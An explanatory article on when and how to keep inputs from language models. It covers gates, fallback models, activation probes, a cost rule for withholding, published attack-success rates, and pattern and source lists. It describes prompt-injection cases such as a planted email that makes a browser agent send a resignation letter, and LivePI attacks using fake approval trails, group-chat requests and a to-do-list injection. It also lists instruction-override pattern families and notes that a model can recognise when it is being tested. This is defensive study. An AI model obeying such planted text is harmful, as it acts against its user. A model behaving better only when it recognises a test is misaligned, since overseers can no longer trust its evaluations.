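# Keeping inputs from an AI model: when to withhold them, how, and at what cost

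## What it means to keep an input from a model

A language model answers from its context, which is all the text and other data it reads when producing an answer. Withholding an input means keeping all or part of it out of a given model's context. Many systems built on language models check an input before the model reads it, then drop it, clean it, or send it to another model or a person. Filtering training data is a different measure, which removes material before a model learns from it. Developers withhold inputs for several unrelated reasons, and they use "blocking" for arrangements that differ considerably in what the model sees.

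*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes a demonstration attack on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which views web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker was another model, which OpenAI had trained to look for weaknesses. It placed an email in the user's inbox with directions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and followed its directions. It sent the resignation letter and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

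This is a prompt injection, which means instructions placed in content a model reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. Newer models follow such instructions less often. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Google has warned that the problem can't be solved once and for all, and the planted email is still a good example of where someone could have stepped in.

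The earliest place to stop the email is before the model reads it. A gate is a check that determines whether an input may reach a given model. Google runs one in its assistant Gemini. If a user asks for a summary of several emails and one contains malicious prompts, Gemini leaves that email out of the summary, and the user sees a notice that something is missing for security reasons. A gate usually judges the email with a classifier, a program (often itself a trained model) that scores how well an input fits a category such as "harmful".

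The developer can also let the model read the email and rely on its judgment. OpenAI trains its browser agent to ignore the attacks that its automated attacker finds. Google also surrounds the content with reminders to stick to the user's task, one of several defenses it describes in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025).

If the model falls for the email anyway, the system can still pause before the letter goes out. OpenAI designs its agents to ask the user for confirmation before certain consequential actions, including sending an email, and a user who reads the request will probably notice a resignation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users of GPT-6 Astra may have to review an action that the safeguards flag, while a task running through the programming interface stops. A developer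 could also remove the model's ability to send email. This is called tool restriction, and it limits the actions a model can take, whatever it has read.

The last place is just before the user sees the answer. That is too late for the resignation, since the letter has already been sent, but it works against harm contained in the answer. For example, when a summary would contain an unsafe link, Google replaces the link with a short notice.

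A gate has to recognise the attack from its text, which can look harmless. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, and in testing it worked half the time. OpenAI thinks input filters usually miss attacks this well developed, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary facts. A confirmation step, by contrast, only has to detect that a letter is about to be sent. But when a gate does catch the email, nothing afterwards depends on the model resisting it.

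### The channels by which inputs arrive

The user in the Atlas demonstration typed nothing dangerous. The trouble came in through the inbox, and an agent has many such openings.

| Channel | What comes through it | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Whatever the user types or pastes | The user, although pasted text may be anyone's |
| Files | Uploads, attachments, shared documents | Whoever wrote or last edited the file |
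| Search results | Web pages and extracts from them | Anyone who can publish a page |
| Tool results | Emails, calendar entries, database records, output of other software | The tool's operator, and everyone who can write to the data it returns; for an inbox, anyone who has the address |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier sessions | The system that writes the notes, drawing on text from the other channels |

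The developer adds its own standing instructions. OpenAI ranks the authority of instructions from itself, developers and users so that a model can settle conflicts between them. The stranger who wrote the web page or email is none of these three, but their text enters the same context. Google calls an attack a direct injection when the attacker types malicious instructions into the prompt, and an indirect injection when the instructions are in outside material such as a document or calendar invitation.

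Memory differs from the other inputs because its text arrived earlier. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers on agent security, lists the memory store as an entry point for attacks. An attacker can plant material there that gradually corrupts the agent's reasoning, and the effects may appear only many steps later. A gate that inspects today's emails will miss what the system wrote in its notes last week unless it also inspects the notes when the model retrieves them.

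Actual gates cover different parts of this table. Anthropic screens everything that its model Claude Fable 5 reads, including memory, search results, files and material from connected services. Text that users never typed can therefore set off a block, as Anthropic warns in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Microsoft offers companies a rule that stops its assistant Copilot from answering prompts that contain, say, credit card numbers. The rule scans text typed into the prompt but not files uploaded with it, so the same card number in a spreadsheet goes through. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the standard input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, according to *Guardrails and human review*. Developers who want checks around every tool call have to attach them to the tools.

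### Reasons for withholding

The reason that gets the most attention is that the user may be an attacker making a dangerous request. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 look for requests to build malware or attack tools, among other things, and for much of the biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Models are trained to decline such requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current training methods not robust enough to rely on alone. People get around this training with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks are easily confused with prompt injections and can use some of the same techniques, but the attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, while in the Atlas case the user was the victim.

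Hostile content from a third party, like the planted email, is a different kind of reason to withhold an input. Withholding it serves the user, who presumably still wants the rest of the task done, so it makes sense to remove as little as possible. Google sometimes leaves out only the malicious item and answers from the others, but at other times it uses none of the content.

A company may keep confidential data from a model even when there is no attacker. For example, it can block Copilot from reading the contents of any email or file labeled "Highly Confidential", though Copilot may still list such an item among its citations.

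An operator may also withhold harmless inputs that the system isn't meant to handle. In OpenAI's example, someone asks a customer support bot to solve 2x + 3 = 11. A small model first checks whether the message is maths homework, and if it is, the expensive model never starts. This saves the operator money and keeps the product to its purpose.

Any gate makes two kinds of mistake. A false negative, or miss, is an input that the gate should have withheld but let through. A false positive, or false alarm, is a legitimate input that it withheld. How much harm each mistake does depends heavily on why the gate exists, and that harm determines whether withholding is worthwhile. A missed homework question wastes a little computation. Microsoft had a more embarrassing miss. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was drawing on emails labelled confidential, despite a rule that forbade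 it. Microsoft traced the fault to a coding error that exposed the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The miss involved no attacker or clever wording. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reasonably argues that an easy test would have found the hole, since confidential messages do end up in Sent Items.

False alarms are less visible from outside, but the companies admit to them. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research for now, because its checks catch so much of that work. Computer security poses a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful requests there look very much like valuable ones from people defending their own systems.

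### Three things called blocking

A message such as "your request was blocked" can describe three different events.

In the first, no model that could answer or act reads the input. (The gate may itself be a model, like the one that looks for homework, but it only decides whether to let the input through.) When Amazon's cloud service catches a prompt with its filters, it returns a preset message, discards the call to the main model and does not charge for it, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. OpenAI's toolkit can also withhold the input this way, but a developer has to turn that option on. By default, the check and the main model start at the same time to reduce delay, so the input is not withheld. By the time the check raises an alarm, the model may already have processed the input and even used its tools, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. The application gets the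 same error in both modes.

In the second, a different model, called the fallback model, reads the input instead. It is usually less capable than the first. When the checks on Fable 5 flag a request about offensive cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps normally re-run it on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged requests in biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capability, so a request that is too risky for Fable 5 to answer can be acceptable for Opus.

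Whether Fable 5 has read the request by then is less clear than the notice suggests. In a sample record in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Fable 5 declines before writing a word, but the record still counts 535 input tokens (words or pieces of words) for that model. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic can send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model "without running the requested model". That wording suggests that Fable 5 did run on the first turn, at least in part. If so, Anthropic keeps the text from Fable 5 in the strict sense only on the later turns.

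In the third, the model reads the input and the system stops the model's answer. Amazon's filters also check the finished response and can replace it with a preset message, in which case the customer still pays for the model's work. Anthropic can cut an answer off partway, and it tells developers to discard the part already received.

Stopping the answer has an advantage over screening the input because the answer is also evidence. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that become recognisable only once the model begins to put them together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared an older defence that judged the prompt and the response separately with a newer one that judged the prompt first and then kept judging the response in light of it. Paid testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older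 defence and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, about half the rate. The ratio is uncertain because it rests on only two jailbreaks of the newer defence, but the lower rate is consistent with the explanation.

A check on the model's own internal activity also belongs to this third kind, although it can look exactly like a gate. As a model works through a text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and it does so again at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that scores them. Kramár and colleagues took theirs from a layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies the activations $x_j$ of each token by a fixed set of learned weights $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens of the prompt. It adds a constant $b$, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function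 $\sigma$, and raises an alarm when

$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, the score above which the system acts on an input. The system can then stop before the model produces a single word of its answer.

Kramár and colleagues call this input monitoring, which is accurate in the sense that the probe judges the prompt, but the model must process the prompt before the probe has anything to score. Because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed, it adds only a little arithmetic. The team's probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model needs for the same job.

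For a dangerous request, it hardly matters that the model processes the input before the probe fires, because the harm would come from the answer, which nobody receives. The same is mostly true of the planted email, provided the probe fires before the agent takes its first action. But if a company's rule is that a certain model must not process a certain confidential contract, a probe inside that model can only detect a violation that has already happened.

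Some checks come even later and block nothing. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for signs of misuse right after it responds. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. Each assessment includes a priority score for human review, but the user already has the answer by the time a reviewer opens the conversation.

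## Deciding whether to withhold an input or trust the model with it

Suppose an agent is about to open an email from a stranger. The developer can withhold the email and lose whatever was useful in it, or let the model read it and risk the model following an attacker's directions. The better choice depends on the chance $p$ that the email is hostile, the chance $m$ that the model mishandles a hostile email it reads, the loss $L$ that results, and the value $V$ lost when the developer withholds a legitimate email.

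Letting the model read the email does damage only if the email is hostile and the model also mishandles it, so the expected loss is $p \cdot m \cdot L$. Withholding costs something only if the email was legitimate, so the expected loss is $(1-p) \cdot V$. The developer should withhold when reading is the costlier choice:

$$p \cdot m \cdot L > (1-p) \cdot V$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p\,(V + mL) > V$, and therefore

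$$p > \frac{V}{V + mL}$$

The fraction on the right is the cut-off. Suppose $V = 1$ and $L = 10{,}000$, so that one successful attack does as much harm as losing ten thousand ordinary emails. If the model mishandles 2% of hostile emails, $mL$ is 200 and the cut-off is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The developer should withhold an email even when the odds are 150 to 1 that it is harmless. If the model mishandles only 0.1%, $mL$ is 10 and the cut-off rises to 1/11, or about 9%. An email with a 3% chance of being hostile should be kept from the weaker model but shown to the stronger one. In general, developers should withhold less from a model that handles hostile input better.

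That conclusion assumes that $L$ stays the same, but it often grows. Developers tend to give better models more tools and more access, and a more capable model can do more damage when someone misuses it. If $m$ falls by a factor of twenty while $L$ grows by the same factor, the cut-off doesn't move. So a developer can reasonably put a stricter gate on a new model than on its predecessor, even if the new model resists attacks better.

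$V$ depends on what happens to the withheld input. If a fallback model can read it, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers, so a developer can tolerate many more false alarms. The formula also counts a withheld hostile input as no loss. That fits the planted resignation email, which contained nothing the user needed, but a web page with an injection may contain the answer the user was looking for.

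The same rule applies to a dangerous request typed by the user. In that case, $m$ is the chance that the model helps when it shouldn't, and $L$ falls mostly on people outside the conversation.

### Where the rule is weak

The algebra is exact, but the numbers that go into it are estimates. A developer can count only the attacks that someone noticed, so any estimate of $p$ based on that count leaves out the rest. $L$ may easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With $m$ at 0.1%, raising $L$ from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers the cut-off from 9% to 1%, but many decisions stay the same. An email with a 20% chance of being hostile is withheld at either cut-off, and one with a 0.1% chance is let through. The developer needs better estimates only for the emails in between.

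A subtler problem is that $p$ and $m$ are linked. The hostile emails that look most ordinary get the lowest estimates of $p$, and the model may be especially likely to fall for them. The restructuring email worked half the time, so $m$ is 50%, and with $L = 10{,}000$ the cut-off is about 0.02%. A developer who used an average $m$ of 2% would wrongly let through an email with a 0.1% chance of being an attack of this quality.

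Attackers also adapt to what the developer does. OpenAI recounts that early injections could be as simple as direct instructions edited into a Wikipedia article. As models got better at ignoring these, attackers turned to social engineering, the kind of pretext con artists use on people. An $m$ measured on last year's attacks is therefore probably too low. $p$ can change too. If a developer stops checking a source because nothing bad has ever come from it, attackers have a new reason to use it.

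Finally, some losses can't sensibly be weighed against the usefulness given up by withholding inputs. It is hard to say how many lost biology answers equal one death from a biological weapon, and the people who would bear the loss have no say in the decision. Averages are also a poor guide for a company that couldn't survive a single loss of size $L$. In these cases a developer can drop $V$ from the calculation and cap the risk. Suppose the developer tolerates at most one successful attack per million inputs. Then $p \cdot m$ can be at most 0.0001%, and at $m = 2\%$ the cut-off for $p$ is 0.005%, however useful the withheld inputs would have been. The developer still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, but doesn't have to decide how many useful answers are worth a life.

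### How current models handle hostile content

Of the four quantities, developers measure only $m$, and they sometimes publish it, usually in a system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It also includes an outside test by the security startup Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks that the startup had collected in early 2026. In both tests, the hostile instructions were in content that the agent came across during a task.

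*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), an academic study, ran a more lifelike test. It set up the AI agent OpenClaw on a real server with working test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The researchers ran 169 attacks with goals such as leaking protected files or emptying the wallet. They counted an attack as a success only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent did what the attacker wanted. They repeated the test with five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

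The technology news site VentureBeat took its rates for Anthropic's models from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which Anthropic published in February 2026. VentureBeat later reported the results for Opus 4.8 against an attacker that adapted its approach to what the model did.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's attacks in third-party content | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
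| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's attacks in third-party content | 1 | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan's attacks on coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks on coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Web browsing in 129 environments | 1 | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards off | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
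| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards off | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards off | Constrained coding tasks | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Five models | OpenClaw with live accounts | 1 for each of 169 attacks | 10.7% to 29.6% | Zhao and colleagues |

These rates don't show which model is safer, because Astra's 0.21% and Opus 4.8's 31.5% come from different attackers, tasks and safeguards. Comparisons within one test are sounder. On GPT-Red's attacks, $m$ fell by a factor of eighteen from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which raises the cut-off from about 0.3% to 4.5% if $V = 1$ and $L = 10{,}000$.

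OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test Astra, which may make the result look better than it is. But Astra also did much better on Gray Swan's attacks and on another test that OpenAI built to provoke bad behaviour. In that test, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a message board full of posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of the runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% but never followed the instructions.

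The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in constrained coding tasks but failed on more than one attempt in six when it operated a computer through its screen. A developer who uses the coding result's $m$ for a browser agent will set the cut-off far too high.

In *LivePI*, all five models complied every time an unverified sender posted a group-chat message that mentioned the agent and asked for something harmful. Those attacks make up 15 of the 169. Against the most resistant model, 18 attacks succeeded in total (10.7%), so outside group chat only 3 of 154 did, or about 2%. The same subtraction for the least resistant model gives 35 of 154, or about 23%. The models may not be the only cause of the group-chat failures. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the software around a model can pass on outside content in a role that normally carries instructions. A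 developer could fix that without changing the model.

All of these rates are for models that now have successors, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The record doesn't support a general rule that successors have a lower $m$. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's robustness score, where higher is better, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission that jailbreak resistance regressed in these two models, after which the company adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured $m$ will be lower than the real one.

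Even for a single model, measured resistance to prompt injection can depend on the test. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, concludes that the model and its safeguards became less effective at blocking prompt injections, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both can be true, since a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another. A developer should give the most weight to the test that most resembles the planned use.

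Some developers publish no rate. VentureBeat found none in Google's card for Gemini 3, which treats prompt injection under mitigations. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* does explain how to produce a useful one. An attacking model proposes injections, gets back a score from the system under attack, and improves its proposals. Google then tests the finished injections on many different conversations that the attacker has never seen, where they must extract whatever sensitive information the conversation contains. Google uses strong attacks because weak ones are poor evidence of how a system holds up against strong ones. A developer with no published figure can run the same kind of test on its own agent, and should distrust a low $m$ that came from a list of well-known attacks.

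TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions against reading any of these percentages as the chance of a real breach. They are shares of attack attempts in a test environment. Such a share is the right value for $m$ in the cost rule, because $p$ separately accounts for how rarely attacks arrive, but $m$ alone does not measure how often a deployed agent will come to harm.

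### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails with one email can send another, usually at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with chance $m$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-m)^k$$

An attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 18% chance of getting through at least once if the success rate per attempt, $m$, is 0.1%, and a 98% chance if it is 2%. The rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to whether a persistent attacker will eventually get through.

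Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Single attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, from which the formula predicts a success rate above 99% by the 25th attempt. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, presumably because the model resisted every attempt in some scenarios. Repeated attempts still more than quadrupled the attacker's success rate, and with Anthropic's safeguards the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

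The same formula can be used to estimate the rate per attempt from the rate over several attempts. If the attempts within each scenario were independent, Gray Swan's 8.5% within 15 attempts implies that Astra's average rate per attempt was at least 0.6%, almost three times the 0.21% from GPT-Red's attacks. (The true average is higher if the scenarios differ in difficulty, because repeated successes in the easy ones add nothing to the 8.5%.) Most of the fortyfold gap between 8.5% and 0.21% comes from the number of attempts, so a developer who compared the two figures directly might overestimate how much the tests disagree.

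Retries affect the cost rule mainly when one decision covers many inputs. A developer who judges each email separately can keep using the rate per attempt, as long as it reflects what the attacker has learned from earlier failures. Putting a sender on an approved list is different. Suppose a legitimate sender would write five useful emails, so $V = 5$, while a hostile one would send 200 attempts. With $m = 0.1\%$ per email, the chance that one of them works is 18%, and the cut-off is

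$$\frac{5}{5 + 0.18 \times 10{,}000} \approx 0.3\%$$

The developer should approve the sender only if the chance that the sender is hostile is below 0.3%. For a single email from the same sender, the cut-off was 9%.

### Sorting requests before building a gate

Nobody can estimate $p$, $L$ and $V$ for every message, so developers sort requests into classes, decide what to do with each class, and then build a gate that recognises them. Anthropic's published scheme for the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 divides requests into four categories.

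Prohibited use includes ransomware, other malware, and sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic intends to block all of it because attackers gain far more from this help than defenders do. In the cost rule, $L$ is huge and $V$ is comparatively small. $V$ isn't zero, because defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. Anthropic blocks those too because the potential harm is so high.

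High-risk dual use is the hardest category because both $L$ and $V$ are large. It includes penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems to find weak points, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do this work routinely, and it looks like an attack because it is meant to imitate one. According to Anthropic, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block this category until Anthropic has better ways to restrict access to people it knows to be acting in good faith.

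Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic doesn't consider it highly concerning, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of it. They allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so that fewer high-risk requests get through along with the low-risk ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and widened it again for Fable 5.1 as the model's cyber capabilities grew. Here, a rising $L$ justifies a stricter gate on a better model.

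Benign use covers debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching, and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic doesn't intend to block any of this, and regards the blocks that do occur as probable false alarms.

The line between high and low risk depends partly on what attackers can already do without the model. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models could not find it, and low-risk otherwise. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. On a draft scale of jailbreak severity, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell then would rate as serious. Today it would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. $L$ should therefore measure the extra harm the model makes possible, and a developer has to revise the classes as other tools catch up.

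The scale also lets a developer rate losses that are hard to value in money. It has five bands, from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. A rough factor between bands is often enough to tell which side of the cut-off an input falls on.

### Who is asking, and with what authority

Two people can send identical requests to test a network's defences when only one of them has the network owner's permission. The two cases differ only in $p$, and the text doesn't reveal that difference. A better model doesn't help much either, because it receives the same text as the gate and no more information about the sender.

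Claims of authority inside the text are very weak evidence of real authority, because attackers make them too. The sender of the restructuring email wrote that the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles. One technique in *LivePI* fabricates a trail of approvals to make a forbidden action look already approved. The group-chat attacks succeeded because the agents trusted unverified people.

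Evidence from outside the text helps. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to a verification programme for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it flagged as potentially high risk.

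The table below applies the cost rule to four inputs, all with $V = 1$. The $m$ for the email is Astra's rate on GPT-Red's attacks, and the other values are illustrative. If the email's $m$ were Sol's rate of 3.77% instead, the cut-off would be 0.3% and the developer should withhold the email. For the security test, $m$ is 50% because a model that can't tell who is asking will also help many of the attackers.

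| Input | $p$ | $m$ | $L$ | Cut-off for $p$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email from a stranger, for an agent that can send email | 1% | 0.21% | 10,000 | 4.5% | Let the model read it |
| Request for working ransomware | 95% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | Withhold |
| Request to break into a company's network as a security test, from an unknown account | 3% | 50% | 10,000 | 0.02% | Withhold |
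| The same request from a security firm that the developer has verified | 0.01% | 50% | 10,000 | 0.02% | Let the model read it |

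## Fixed rules: word lists, source lists and document labels

The simplest gates need no trained model. Someone specifies in advance what to keep out, and software checks each input's wording, source or attached label against those rules.

### Matching words and patterns

A keyword gate searches the text for each entry on a list and acts if it finds one. Many use regular expressions, patterns that allow alternatives and gaps. A single expression can match "cancel" followed within a few words by "booking", "room" or "reservation".

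Suppose a hotel runs a chat assistant but wants staff to handle cancellations, so a gate has to keep messages about cancellations from the model. The table shows what three rules would do with four messages.

| Message | Is it a cancellation? | Rule: "cancel" | Rule: "cancel my booking" | Rule: "cancel" or "no longer need" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please cancel my booking | Yes | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
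| My flight was cancelled, so I'll arrive a day late | No | Withheld | Let through | Withheld |
| We no longer need the room | Yes | Let through | Let through | Withheld |
| We no longer need a cot in the room | No | Let through | Let through | Withheld |

The first rule stops a message from a guest who wants to keep the booking and misses one from a guest who wants to give it up. The longer phrase removes the false alarm but still misses the second guest's message. Adding "no longer need" catches that message, but it brings back the false alarm about the flight and creates another about the cot. The hotel could write a list that gets all four messages right, but the next guest may write "Something has come up and we can't make it". *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes the same problem with attacks, because a filter holds a finite set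 of patterns and the number of possible injections is unlimited.

A list works best on inputs that closely resemble the ones its author had in mind. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran 26 pattern-based detectors from the open-source tool prompt-shield on several public collections. They caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in a collection of mostly blunt commands to override earlier instructions, but only 1 of 60 in a collection of mostly reworded attacks.

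False alarms also varied widely. The detectors flagged 3 of 339 harmless questions in a set that deliberately uses attack-like vocabulary, but 56 of 176 harmless requests in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. They flagged only 44 of AgentHarm's 176 harmful requests, fewer than they flagged among the harmless ones. The detectors look for injections, but an AgentHarm request is harmful or harmless because of the task it asks for. A developer can't assume that a list written for one category will work for another.

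Pattern matching takes very little compute. Munirathinam's main evaluation puts about 2,000 inputs through four versions of the tool in roughly four minutes, or about 30 milliseconds per check. The results are also easy to audit, because the same text and list always give the same answer. (Munirathinam left a trained classifier out of one comparison partly because its output varied between runs and machines.) An auditor can point to the exact words that triggered the gate. But the log omits messages that matched nothing, so someone has to read a sample of the messages that got through to find the misses.

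### The pattern layer in *LivePI*

Zhao and colleagues attacked the OpenClaw agent with 169 injections and also tested a defence whose first layer is a pattern gate. The gate runs when the agent's software assembles the prompt, just before the model reads it. It converts the prompt to a standard form that keeps each conversation turn with its role, such as system or user, and then scans for six families of patterns.

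| Family | What the patterns look for |
|---|---|
| Instruction override | Text telling the model to ignore or replace its earlier instructions |
| Policy bypass | Requests to reveal hidden prompts or passwords, or to switch off safety rules |
| Authority spoofing | Text posing as the system or an administrator, or claiming their approval |
| Data exfiltration | Attempts to send prompts or secrets to an outside destination |
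| Hidden content | Instructions in parts of a web page's code that a reader would not see |
| Structured cue | Suspicious names for data fields, such as one that refers to a jailbreak |

For each match, the gate records the rule, the location, a short snippet and a severity score. It combines the scores into a verdict of allow, review or block.

Without the defence, 46 of the 169 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, and with it none did. But the defence has a second layer, which checks every action before the agent carries it out. The researchers did not test the first layer separately, so the experiment does not show how many of the 46 attacks its patterns would have stopped alone.

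The number is almost certainly below 46. Four of the successful attacks used a software package with harmful code that runs when the agent loads it, so the patterns have no telltale text to match. Another was a group-chat message requesting a small cryptocurrency payment, which doesn't obviously belong to any of the six families. But a match in the first layer can cause the second to require human approval for a later action, so the patterns may help even when they let a prompt through. Zhao and colleagues tailored the defence to the attacks in their own benchmark and see substantial room for improvement in the patterns. The 0% is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would work against other people's attacks.

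### Lists of sources

With a source list, the gate looks up an input's identifier, such as a web address, a sender's domain or a file's location, without examining the text. A blocklist keeps out the sources on it and admits everything else, while an allowlist admits only the sources on it. The lookup takes almost no computation, though somebody has to maintain the list. An auditor can check the gate's decisions using only the list and a record of the identifiers.

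Microsoft is testing a rule of this kind for Copilot. According to Office365ITPros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), the service compares the sender's domain with the company's registered domains when an email arrives, and Copilot can't use the email if there is no match. (DLP stands for data loss prevention, Microsoft's name for rules that control where a company's information can go.) When the site tried the rule on a message from Google about payments, the message stayed in the inbox but Copilot couldn't find it. The rule has been in public preview since June 2026, and Microsoft (2026) now plans to release it generally in June 2027.

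The wording of an attack makes no difference to such a rule. The restructuring email that fooled ChatGPT half the time would fail if it came from an outside address. An attacker would have to take over a colleague's account or get the text in by another route.

The rule blocks harmless outside email along with hostile email, and Office365ITPros notes that some companies get a lot of valuable information from outside email. In the cost rule, $p$ becomes the share of all outside email that is hostile. If the model mishandles 2% of hostile emails, as in the earlier example, the block is worthwhile only when more than one outside email in 201 is hostile. Most employees surely receive far fewer hostile emails than that. For an executive's mailbox, where an attack could do a hundred times the damage, the cut-off falls to about one in 20,000. Office365ITPros suggests limiting the block to accounts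 like this.

Browser agents use lists of allowed or blocked websites. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes an extension that lets Claude read and operate web pages but bars it from adult sites and known sources of pirated content. Companies can add their own blocklist or allowlist, and Anthropic advises them to start with a restrictive allowlist. In organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law switched on, the extension is off by default. Even after an owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows some. The lists restrict only the model. If a user types a blocked address into the browser built into Claude's desktop app, the page still loads, but Anthropic disables Claude's tools on it.

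A category blocklist stops only the sites on it, and Anthropic thinks its own list probably doesn't include every site in the barred categories. Its help pages are also inconsistent about banks. According to the safety page, Claude asks for permission before it opens a financial site, but the troubleshooting page lists banking among the categories blocked by default. A company that cares about the difference can check by trying a bank's address.

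The identifier can also be a poor guide to whether text can be trusted. Microsoft lets up to five linked Microsoft 365 organisations work together as one, but its email rule still counts messages between them as external. The opposite mistake, trusting a location that holds a stranger's text, is more dangerous. Early attackers planted injections in Wikipedia, a site that many companies would put on an allowlist. In *LivePI*, Zhao and colleagues hid instructions in a to-do list on the agent's own machine, where a rule that trusted local files would have let all 50 attacks through. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 17 of them.

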